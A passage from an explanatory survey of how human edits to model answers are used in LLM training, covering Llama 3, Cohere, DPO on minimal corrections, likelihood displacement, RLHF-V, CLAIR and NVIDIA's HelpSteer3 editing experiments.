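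The nearest thing to evidence that rewriting helped Meta's models also comes from the vision work. Meta assembled a small set of examples in which people or its best models had rewritten and verified every answer, and trained on it with DPO. Human ratings rose significantly and benchmark scores didn't fall. But Meta doesn't separate the effect of human rewrites from that of model rewrites, or the effect of rewriting from that of choosing examples so strictly, so the gain can't be credited to human editing.

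### Editing only the winners

Llama 3's annotators edited answers that had already won a comparison, which makes the edits look better than they are. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the annotator always picks the better of two. The winners will average 0.56 and the losers −0.56. If the annotator then makes every winner 0.3 worse, the edited answers will still average 0.26 better than the model's answers overall and 0.83 better than the rejected ones. The correct baseline is the chosen answer before editing, because only that comparison shows that the edits made it worse.

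Picking from more samples is also a strong alternative to editing. On the same assumptions, the best of ten answers would average 1.54, so an edit to the better of two would have to add almost a full point to match it. Real reward models sometimes pick the wrong answer, so in practice the edit would need to add less. In some areas extra samples may not help at all. For tool use, Meta saw no gain from rejection sampling on its tests and relied on human choices and edits instead.

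The person who picks the preferred answer also edits it, so one person's taste shapes both the choice and the edit. Llama 3's annotators also held the conversations with the models. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. Letting that person edit the answer can only increase this risk.

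Edits should help most when both answers are bad, the case Scialom described. But two equally bad answers will often get a rating of "slightly" or "marginally" better, and Meta trained only on pairs with one of the two stronger ratings. Meta doesn't mention an exception for edited answers, and without one it would have discarded some of its most useful corrections. Its rule for tool use avoided this by having annotators edit a message only if both candidates had major problems.

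Meta once filtered its training data to keep only the code answers that a model acting as judge had given a perfect score. Benchmark results got worse because the filter had mostly removed difficult prompts. Meta then had some of the answers to the hardest prompts revised until they passed, and performance recovered.

### Editing at other laboratories

Cohere's procedure for Command A is the published method most similar to Meta's. Annotators rated two answers separately and rewrote the better one only if the ratings differed and it had not received the top rating. This avoids editing answers that are already excellent, which an edit could improve only slightly and might make worse. But it also skips every tie, including those where both answers are equally poor. Cohere used the rewrites as SFT targets as well as in preference pairs, so they influenced the language model more directly than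 Meta's edits seem to have done.

In later rounds, Cohere had a reward model score human-written answers alongside new ones from its models and kept the human ones where the models did badly. This checked the annotators' work, but not independently, because Cohere had trained its reward models on preference data that included the rewrites, presumably ranked above the answers they replaced. The scores may therefore have favored the annotators' style.

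For difficult tasks in other languages, Cohere had people correct model drafts when it wanted more data, and write from scratch when it wanted the highest quality. Meta, by contrast, gave annotators model drafts to start from when writing conversations about images, and reported that this improved both the quantity and the quality of their work. Neither company published measurements of these effects.

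Cohere's results differ by subject. In mathematics, synthetic data beat human-written data. In programming, newly invented synthetic examples helped small models but did almost nothing for large ones, which needed human annotation and variations on existing data.

Reports from 2026 give human editing less prominence. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT data made up of successful reasoning attempts, some from earlier reinforcement learning. *Motif 3* (2026) took most of its SFT data from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets and used a preliminary model to find the decisions that tended to go wrong in failed attempts. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians review sample answers, describe ideal behavior and identify failures, which is feedback rather than rewriting. Companies disclose little, which limits any comparison. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open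 model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

### When the annotator knows less than the model

Lambert also writes that developers now use people mainly to supply prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. These are the tasks where an annotator is most likely to be wrong when the model is right.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found this among leading physicists. They collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 in a single run, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions.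 In every such case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

Had those specialists been editing the model's answers, they could have replaced correct results with incorrect ones, and Meta's ranking rule would have put the incorrect ones first. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *f* the chance that an annotator fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that the annotator breaks a right one. Editing changes the share of right answers by

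$$(1-p)\,f - p\,b$$

This is positive only if *f*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that gets 49 of 50 problems right, the annotator must be more than 49 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 50 under the same conditions, the ratio only has to exceed about 1.2. An annotator who fixes 80% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 54% to 88% and lower the stronger model's from 98% to about 95%.

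The weaker models also made mistakes that a specialist would catch easily. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for a five-dimensional problem unchanged in four dimensions. Unlike physics calculations, which have a single right answer, many edits concern tone or what a particular reader needs, and the annotator may well be the better judge of those.

Chandra and colleagues found the specialists' errors because they rechecked both answers when the two disagreed. An annotation team could do the same when an edit changes a final result, by having someone work through the problem again before the edit enters the training data.

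## Training on the original and its correction as a pair

After checking a correction, a developer has to decide whether to use the original answer in training too. SFT uses only the correction, while DPO trains the model to favor the correction over the original. DPO behaves oddly when the two answers differ by only a few words, even though it seems well suited to edits.

### The loss on a one-word correction

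For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π with the subscript "ref" is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the edited answer, and the second does the same for the original. The loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with these logarithms, multiplied by β, in place of a reward model's scores. Before training, both logarithms are zero, so every pair has a loss of 0.69.

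In the library example, the original is "The library closes at 6 on Saturday" and the correction changes 6 to 4. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so we can compare the two answers token by token. Both begin "The library closes at". The text before each of these words is the same in both answers, so the model gives them the same probabilities and their terms cancel exactly. Most of the training signal comes from the next word, where the answers differ. The words "on Saturday" appear in both answers but follow different numbers. The model may give them slightly different probabilities, so their terms cancel only in part.

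Suppose training raises the probability of "4" from 0.05 to 0.15 and lowers the probability of "6" from 0.80 to 0.70. If the last two words contribute nothing, the expression in square brackets is ln(0.15/0.05) − ln(0.70/0.80), which equals 1.23. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

Ignoring the shared words is an advantage if they were already fine. But *TAB-PO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO for structured output, points out that if the model gave a word in the shared opening a low probability, DPO doesn't directly raise it. SFT would raise it directly.

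How far the signal concentrates on the edit depends on the length of the text. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that it does so if

$$S\,\varepsilon < \sqrt{P}\,\delta$$

Suppose the two versions share *S* tokens, each adding at most ε to the training signal, and differ in *P* tokens, each adding at least δ. The changed tokens are guaranteed to outweigh the shared ones if *S*ε < *P*δ. With one changed token and 100 shared ones, each shared token must add less than a hundredth of what the changed one does. A long document could easily fail that test. *TAB-PO* calls the result gradient dilution, meaning training adjusts the model on words that don't decide whether the answer is right.

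The position of an edit also matters. If the annotator had written "On Saturday the library closes at 4", the two answers would differ from the first word and nothing would cancel exactly.

### When both answers become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in probability, so it can fall while the corrected answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of "4" from 0.05 to 0.04 and that of "6" from 0.80 to 0.08. The expression in brackets is now 2.08 and the loss is 0.59, lower than in the previous example, but the model is less likely to give the right time than it was before training. The remaining 0.88 of the probability is now on words that appear in neither answer, such as "5".

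Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. That was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". But when they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

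Their explanation relies on how a model represents words. Each word is a vector, a list of numbers that partly encodes its meaning. Subtracting the rejected word's vector from the preferred word's gives a direction, and DPO raises the probability of words whose vectors point that way. If the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of either word.

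The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had a Llama 3 model answer unsafe prompts twice, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Human corrections usually stay close to the original, so it matters whether similar wording is enough to cause the problem. Pal and colleagues suggested in *Smaug* (2024) that it is, and that the risk is greatest for pairs with a small edit distance relative to their length. Their fix adds a loss term that keeps the preferred answer probable, much as SFT does. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names the similarity of the two answers as an important cause.

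Razin and colleagues tested the claim about edit distance, and it failed. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, sorted them by edit distance, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers became more likely in almost every group, including the most similar ones. Sorting the pairs by a measure of their own, the CHES score, predicted the size of the drop perfectly:

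$$\text{CHES} = \langle H', H\rangle - \lVert H'\rVert^2$$

*H'* is the sum of the vectors the model computes for the preferred answer, and *H* is the same sum for the rejected one. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means more displacement.

For a small correction, *H* and *H'* are nearly equal and the score is close to zero. Cutting a passage leaves the original longer than the correction. In current models the inner products are almost always positive, so a cut usually raises the score, and adding text lowers it. By this measure, DPO is riskier on edits from annotators who trim answers than on edits from those who expand them. Razin and colleagues similarly found that in high-scoring ordinary preference pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one.

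Their test doesn't settle the question for human edits, though, because UltraFeedback's pairs are separate answers to the same prompt. Few of them resemble a draft and its correction, so Pal and colleagues could still be right about pairs that differ by a word.

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Discarding most of the pairs costs little when a model wrote them, but a developer who has paid people for every correction will probably prefer the SFT term.

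### Human corrections of image descriptions

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is one of the clearest tests of DPO on human corrections. Annotators corrected false statements in about 1,400 answers by Muffin, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

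The researchers chose corrections over rankings because two separate answers differ in many ways at once. One may be more accurate, but it may also use different words for the same thing, or have some habit that happens to correlate with accuracy in the data. A model can learn the habit instead of the accuracy. A correction removes most of these other differences and also supplies the right answer.

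They modified DPO to give each token in a corrected segment five times the weight of an unchanged one. They also trained the model on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with human-labeled answers. People then checked the model's answers on 146 test items for false statements:

| Share of answers with a false statement | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
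| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction applies only to objects. The share of answers with any false statement fell by about a quarter, and half of that drop came from VQAv2. For objects and positions, however, VQAv2 alone didn't help, so the improvement there came from the corrections. Weighted DPO beat ordinary DPO overall by three answers out of 146, which could easily be chance.

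The model became slightly less helpful overall. GPT-4's ratings of its conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but the ratings of its detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and those of its complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. The same data and method also helped another model, LLaVA, less. Its rate of false statements fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, perhaps because the annotators had corrected Muffin's mistakes and not LLaVA's.

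Yu and colleagues also trained Muffin on 2,200 human rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Muffin made false statements at a similar rate when trained on only 200 corrections. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a correction than from a ranking, but the two datasets came from different projects and may have differed in more than format. Corrections also take longer to make, so a tenfold reduction in examples reduces working hours by a smaller factor.

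Later methods also treat tokens differently. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that ordinary DPO multiplies every token's contribution by the same β. *TD-DPO* (2026), developed for conversations about autism therapy, uses pairs that differ in a few key tokens and gives changed and shared tokens separate weights. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer if penalizing them seems likely to harm the preferred one. This could suit edits well, since a correction keeps most of the words in the rejected draft.

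### Corrections that the model would rarely write

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, identify another difficulty with corrected answers. The model wrote the original, so it assigns that text a relatively high probability, but it may assign almost none to the correction. DPO measures progress relative to the starting model. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, that thousandfold gain weakens the training signal, even though the model still almost never writes the answer. On 200 heavily revised answers, they found that ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of the revised text.

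Their remedy is to train on the corrections by SFT first, along with reference answers, and then run their version of DPO. They tested it on two LLaVA models with 4,800 examples. The table shows how often the models' image descriptions contained objects that weren't there:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
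| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

The two steps together did far better than either alone. The trained models also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the pictures (47.9% instead of 51.6% for the smaller model), so some of the gain came from naming fewer objects overall. GPT-4V made the corrections, so the experiment supports this way of using edits but doesn't test the quality of human ones.

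Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, propose training without corrections. They sample several answers from the model and train a classifier to pick one without false statements as the preferred answer and one with them as the rejected answer. They also give a proof that training on text from outside the model leaves the model's most likely error more likely than the correct alternatives. But those alternatives exclude the correct word that appears in the training answer, so the proof doesn't show that a model can't learn a correction. Their method also drops any prompt for which every sampled answer contains a false statement, which is where a human correction would help most.

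Developers can also make near-identical pairs by inserting errors into good answers, as Meta did for its vision models. Yang and colleagues object that the model may never make the inserted errors on its own. A human edit, by contrast, starts from an error the model made. In their comparison, a model trained with POVID, a method that inserts errors, still described objects that weren't in the image in 34.3% of its answers, compared with 34.7% without that training.

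### Revisions written by a stronger model

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of an answer and its revision with ordinary preference pairs under matched conditions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts. In the CLAIR dataset, GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer, with instructions to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible, and the revision became the preferred answer. In the ordinary preference dataset, Llama answered each prompt twice and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better answer. A third dataset paired Llama's answer with a fresh one by GPT-4 Turbo.

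They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with several other losses, including their own APO-zero:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_{y'}) + \sigma(r_y)$$

Here $r_{y'}$ and $r_y$ are the changes in log-probability from the DPO loss for the revised and original answers, each multiplied by β. The first term rewards making the revised answer more likely, and the second rewards making the original less likely. DPO rewards only the gap between the two changes. The table gives the gains in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The untrained model scored about 41%.

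| Pairs and loss | June version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Revised pairs, DPO | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| Ordinary pairs, DPO | 4.00 | 5.20 |
| Revised pairs, APO-zero | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Ordinary pairs, APO-zero | 4.65 | 5.35 |

With DPO, the revised pairs were no better than the ordinary ones on the August questions and clearly worse on the June questions. They did better only with APO-zero, a loss that explicitly raises the probability of the revision, which fits the evidence on likelihood displacement. These figures are also too high for every method, because each is the best of 18 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), picked by their scores on the same benchmark. Averaged over all checkpoints, revised pairs with APO-zero gained 2.93 and 4.39 points, still the best result of any combination. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, ordinary pairs did better.

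The same strong model wrote the fresh answers and the revisions, which makes comparing them especially useful. With DPO, the fresh answers lowered Llama's June score by 5.00 points and its August score by 3.10. With SFT, they raised the August score by 5.05 points, compared with 2.70 for the revisions. The revisions worked better in preference pairs, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute to fewer irrelevant differences between the paired answers. *DCRM* (2025) uses a similar idea to score preference pairs, combining the difference in quality with the edit distance and the difference in probability.

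However, the revisions differed from their originals by an average of 1,108 character changes, only 12% fewer than the 1,258 between two separate answers by Llama. In the paper's example, Llama miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the count from two to three, but also adds that Paris is a culinary capital, which the table doesn't mention.

CLAIR therefore shows that a model can learn more from revised pairs than from ordinary pairs if the reviser is much stronger than the model and the loss suits the pairs. It can't show that human annotators revise as well or as consistently as one model following one prompt. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues distinguish CLAIR from the human edits behind Llama 3's three-way rankings, and they think those edits were meant to produce larger differences in quality.

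They also explain how human edits could do harm even when each one is an improvement. Suppose an annotator raises a poor answer from 6 out of 10 to 8, but the model usually writes answers worth 9. Making the edited answer more likely would then make the model worse. For such data they propose another loss, APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the original's more. To choose correctly between the two losses, a developer must compare the edited answers with what the model usually writes, as well as with the originals.

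### Targets, preferences and costs compared

Misra and colleagues put the three uses of an edit into one theory. Their main assumption about users, the balance equation, is

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator on the left is the probability that a user who receives *y* edits it into *y'*, and the denominator is the probability of the reverse edit. On the right, π with a star is the ideal model. If the ideal model would write "closes at 4" twice as often as "shuts at 4", users must be twice as likely to change "shuts" to "closes" as to make the reverse edit.

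From this it follows that edits obey the Bradley-Terry formula, which justifies using DPO on them:

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *c* is the average amount of editing users would do to an answer. The ideal model is the one that best balances a low *c* against staying close to the starting model. "Ideal" therefore refers to what these users would leave alone, even if it is incorrect. If they regularly changed the right closing time to a wrong one, the wrong time would be the goal under this theory.

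Under these assumptions, each way of using the edits has a weakness. SFT needs relatively few edits but inherits whatever the users left unfixed. DPO can in principle get as close to the ideal as the developer likes, even from partial edits, because it needs only the direction of each improvement. But it needs more edits when the pairs poorly cover the answers the trained model might give, and when training moves the model further from where it started. Learning to predict how much editing an answer will need, then reducing that amount by reinforcement learning, works best if the amount follows a simple rule and the starting model already writes good answers fairly often. Misra and colleagues also tested two ways of combining SFT and DPO. One adds the two losses, with a weight on the SFT loss. The other trains separate models by SFT, by DPO and by the combined loss, then chooses among them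 during use. It usually picks the model whose answers have needed the least editing on average, but gives a bonus to models it has tried less often.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen 3 32B edited them. The table shows the number of changes per token of draft over 200 test tasks, so lower is better. "Full" means the training edits applied all of a user's preferences, and "partial" means they applied only some.

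| Method | Summaries, full | Summaries, partial | Emails, full | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

DPO beat SFT on partial edits in both tasks, as the theory predicts. On summaries, the combined loss left less than half as much editing as either loss alone. This may be because the SFT part counters likelihood displacement by keeping the edited answer probable while the DPO part makes the original less probable. A result from Yang and colleagues offers some support for this. Their loss also contains a term that keeps the preferred answers probable, and when they removed it, the share of the smaller model's answers that repeated endlessly rose from 0.6% to 6.7%. Misra and colleagues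 saw the same kind of repetition after DPO.

On emails with partial edits, though, the combined loss did no better than no training, and DPO alone did much better. No method was best in every column. In their worst columns, SFT was 0.58 behind the best method and DPO was 0.87 behind, while the combined loss and choosing during use were each only 0.16 behind. The pattern was similar when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user in the tests.

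The tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, which gave its simulated user a hidden preference for each type of document. For example, summaries of news articles had to be playful and suit young children, while summaries of research papers had to read like tweets, with emojis. These preferences concern style, and the simulated user applies them without getting tired or adding misremembered facts, both of which a human editor might do.

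When the researchers asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always made changes, even if the draft already satisfied the preference, a problem that resembles a human one. They had to add a step in which GPT-4 first decided whether the draft needed editing. Three people who edited drafts from the paper's own system to fit a stated preference left 60% of them unchanged.

That system changes the prompt instead of training the model. GPT-4 describes in words the preference behind each edit, and the system adds the descriptions from similar documents to the prompt for the next draft. This reduced editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails compared with no learning. But when the researchers inferred a single preference from early edits across all document types, total editing on summaries rose from about 48,000 tokens to 65,000. A developer who trains on pooled edits from people with different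 needs runs the same risk.

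## NVIDIA's HelpSteer3: written feedback before editing

Llama 3's annotators judged and edited the same answers. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains language models, in which one group of annotators wrote feedback on each answer and a separate group edited the answer to fit that feedback. NVIDIA published the original answers with the feedback and the edits, so anyone can compare what the reviewers wanted with what the editors did.

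### From reviews to edits

NVIDIA took prompts from two collections of ChatGPT conversations. Two different models answered each prompt, chosen from a pool whose smallest model had 2 billion parameters. Three to five annotators then each wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on every answer, starting with a rating on a five-point scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could check facts on the internet, but NVIDIA barred them from using language models. Over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries worked on the dataset.

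For each answer, NVIDIA kept the three reviews whose verdicts agreed most. The researchers had read early reviews and found that a lone dissenter, such as one person who called an answer slightly helpful when four others called it perfect, was usually wrong. The rule is sensible in general, but on a hard question the dissenter may be the only person who noticed an error.

Reviewers with similar verdicts can still contradict one another. *HelpSteer 3*, the web page that accompanies NVIDIA's dataset, gives an example of a model's JavaScript program for scrambling a text. One reviewer found a mistake in how the program inserted letters, and another called the code fully correct. The third complained that it didn't reverse the words or limit the input to 20 words, although it did both. No editor could satisfy all three, and an editor who trusted the third would try to fix parts of the code that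 already worked.

Editors received the reviews, revised the answer and briefly summarized their changes. NVIDIA excluded answers that most reviewers had rated perfectly helpful, because they left nothing meaningful to improve, and answers that most had rated not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. The first exclusion resembles Cohere's rule for Command A.

Because of that rule, the edits used for training include no examples of an editor leaving a good answer alone. When NVIDIA uses its trained system, a model writes ten comments on each answer, and the system discards any that call the answer perfect. If no comments remain, the editing model gets a placeholder along with the usual instruction to edit.

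The editing dataset contains 14,461 edits. To identify which comments the editors had acted on, NVIDIA had a Llama model read each summary of changes and remove the comments that the summary didn't address. NVIDIA also removed reviews that found nothing to improve, which left an average of 2.3 comments per edit. The filter makes the editors look more obedient than they were, because if an editor ignored one of three comments, it removed that comment and kept the edit. It also couldn't detect changes that nobody had requested.

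### Edits that ignored the feedback

In the early rounds, many editors changed whatever they thought needed changing. NVIDIA says this was partly its own fault, because it hadn't made clear to its vendor that edits must follow the feedback. The vendor later redid some of the work, which left 3,274 answers with two edits each, one that NVIDIA calls "bad" and one "good". A bad edit contains changes the feedback didn't call for. NVIDIA notes that such an edit may still improve the answer. No readers rated the two edits for quality.

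One answer explained "tourism marriage", or traveling somewhere to get married. A reviewer thought its point about "unique experiences" was too generic to include. The good edit only deleted that point. The bad edit deleted that point and one about the local economy, and added advice that some couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad. A reader might well prefer the bad edit because the advice is useful.

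In another example, a model told a user that "Power Gum" was a chewing gum made by Power Gum LLC, and the user replied "No". The model then apologized for making this up and offered to search the web. One reviewer pointed out that Power Gum is a fishing accessory. The good edit added the fishing product but also repeated the claim about Power Gum LLC, which the user had just rejected. The bad edit said the model didn't know who made Power Gum and suggested the user look it up. The edit NVIDIA ranked lower seems more honest.

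The overall pattern may differ from these two examples. When the researchers inspected a sample of cases where editors disagreed with the feedback, they found that the reviewers were right more often, perhaps much more often. They don't give a count or describe a blind comparison.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by incentives. A reviewer who points out a serious fault has no more work to do, but an editor who agrees has to fix it. Editors therefore have a reason to overlook faults that need a lot of rewriting, and to delete text rather than write more. The researchers support this with the change in length:

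| Type of edit | Average original length (characters) | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 1,717 | −122 |
| Good edits of the same answers | 1,717 | +33 |
| All edits, general prompts | 1,715 | +34 |
| All edits, science and engineering | 1,609 | −28 |
| All edits, coding | 2,244 | +782 |
| All edits, languages other than English | 1,141 | −91 |

The bad edits shortened the answers by only 7% on average, and the changes varied so widely (standard deviation of 804 characters) that many bad edits probably lengthened the answer. A developer therefore couldn't identify bad edits by their length.

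Incentives are a plausible explanation, but the length figures don't establish it. If reviewers often asked for missing information, editors who ignored them would produce shorter answers even if they worked just as hard. Editors and reviewers may also have had different ideas of a good answer. For general prompts, people in Mexico made up 44% of the editors but only 3% of the reviewers. To test the incentive explanation, NVIDIA could have paid some editors by the hour and others by the task, then compared their edits.

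NVIDIA encouraged reviewers of code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed Google's style guides. The researchers think editors made the code longer by adding comments and explanations and by handling unusual cases. Some of the extra length therefore came from NVIDIA's guidelines, whether or not the person who asked for the code wanted a longer answer.

More text also gives an editor more chances to make mistakes. In the coding example on the dataset page, reviewers wanted an explanation of airline customers' buying patterns as well as database queries. The editor added the explanation, and the summary of changes describes the edit as improving correctness, but the editor left the heading "Conclusion" inside the last code block, where it would cause a database error.

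### Why the editing model copied its input

NVIDIA used the dataset to train a model that writes comments and another that edits. Both started from Llama 3.3 70B. The editing model learned by SFT, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y'_t \mid x,\, y,\, f,\, y'_{<t}\right)$$

Here *f* is the feedback. In ordinary SFT on edited answers, the model is given only the prompt *x*, but this model is also given the original answer *y* and can copy from it.

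After this training, the model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. None of the human editors had done this. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to copy as a shortcut. Human editors keep most of the original words, especially near the beginning, so copying gives a low loss on most tokens.

That is probably only part of the explanation, because a model that copies has a high loss on the words that change. A copied word with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while a changed word with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, as much as nearly 700 copied words.

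NVIDIA generated the edits with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and this probably contributed. Suppose ten sentences in an answer could be better, and an editor has an independent 20% chance of changing each one. The editor will change at least one of them 89% of the time. But a model that has learned these odds perfectly will give copying each sentence four times the probability of changing it, so greedy decoding will copy all ten unchanged.

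To stop the copying, NVIDIA trained a reward model on equal numbers of pairs in which the good edit ranked above the bad edit and pairs in which it ranked above the unchanged original. NVIDIA then trained the editing model by reinforcement learning to get higher scores from this reward model, and the copying stopped.

Ending the copying hardly changed the quality of the answers. The score on Arena Hard, a test with difficult prompts, rose from 86.4 to 87.0, and the score on AlpacaEval, a test with easier ones, fell from 64.4 to 62.8. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The answers previously left unchanged may not have needed much editing, or the new edits may have helped about as often as they hurt. The reward model's training data also included no cases where leaving the answer alone was the right choice, so this training could encourage small, needless changes like those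 demand planners make.

### How much the trained editor improved answers

Arena Hard has 500 prompts, more than half of them about coding. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval works similarly with 805 simpler prompts, but corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows scores for edited and unedited answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a strong NVIDIA model, and the weaker Llama 3.3 70B.

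| System | Arena Hard | 95% confidence interval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, no editing | 85.0 | 83.5–86.5 | 57.6 |
| Nemotron writes the comments and edits | 84.6 | 83.1–85.8 | 64.6 |
| Trained model comments, Nemotron edits | 85.4 | 83.8–86.8 | 66.2 |
| Trained models comment and edit, before reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 84.9–87.9 | 64.4 |
| Trained models comment and edit, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 85.5–88.7 | 62.8 |
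| Editor trained without feedback, no reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 83.1–85.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.3, no editing | 62.4 | 59.9–64.9 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.3, trained models comment and edit | 74.8 | 73.1–77.2 | 36.9 |

The full system raised Nemotron's Arena Hard score by 2 points, but the confidence intervals overlap. The overlap doesn't prove that the gain was due to chance. All the systems answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could have detected a smaller difference, but the researchers don't report one. Each score also comes from a single trained model, and another training run might have produced a different result.

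Only part of that gain can come from the human edits, because the system also learned from the human reviews. The fairest comparison uses only the rows in which the trained model wrote the comments. When Nemotron edited its own answers using those comments, it scored 85.4. The trained editor scored 86.4 before reinforcement learning and 87.0 after. Training on human edits may therefore have added 1 to 2 points, but the intervals are wide enough that it may have added nothing. On AlpacaEval, Nemotron's own edits scored higher than the trained editor's.

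Llama 3.3 improved by 12.4 points on Arena Hard, which is far too much to be chance. But its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval rose by only 1.9 points, not much more than the standard error of either score. Editing made Llama's answers about 29% longer on a third benchmark, so some of the Arena Hard gain could reflect the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers also didn't test how well Llama 3.3 would have edited its own answers without training on human edits, and a second attempt alone might have helped.

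Training the editor without feedback lowered its Arena Hard score from 86.4 to 84.5, half a point below Nemotron with no editing. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback matters on difficult prompts. This makes sense, because the human editors were responding to specific complaints, and without those complaints the training data doesn't show why the text changed. But the intervals for these scores overlap too, so the drop below unedited Nemotron is not evidence that the edits did harm. On AlpacaEval, the editor trained without feedback scored higher than any other system.

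Another experiment gives some evidence that feedback helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a model revised faulty answers to hard prompts. It fixed the problem 54.7% of the time with the user's feedback and 48.5% of the time without it.

The size of the editing model also mattered. Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same human reviews and edits, without reinforcement learning. These models lowered the Arena Hard score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.3 to 15.8 and its AlpacaEval score from 20.9 to 16.9. The 70-billion-parameter versions raised the same model's Arena Hard score to 34.0. A poor result from training on edits may therefore be due to the size of the editing model rather than the quality of the edits.

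### The human check and the comparison with extra samples

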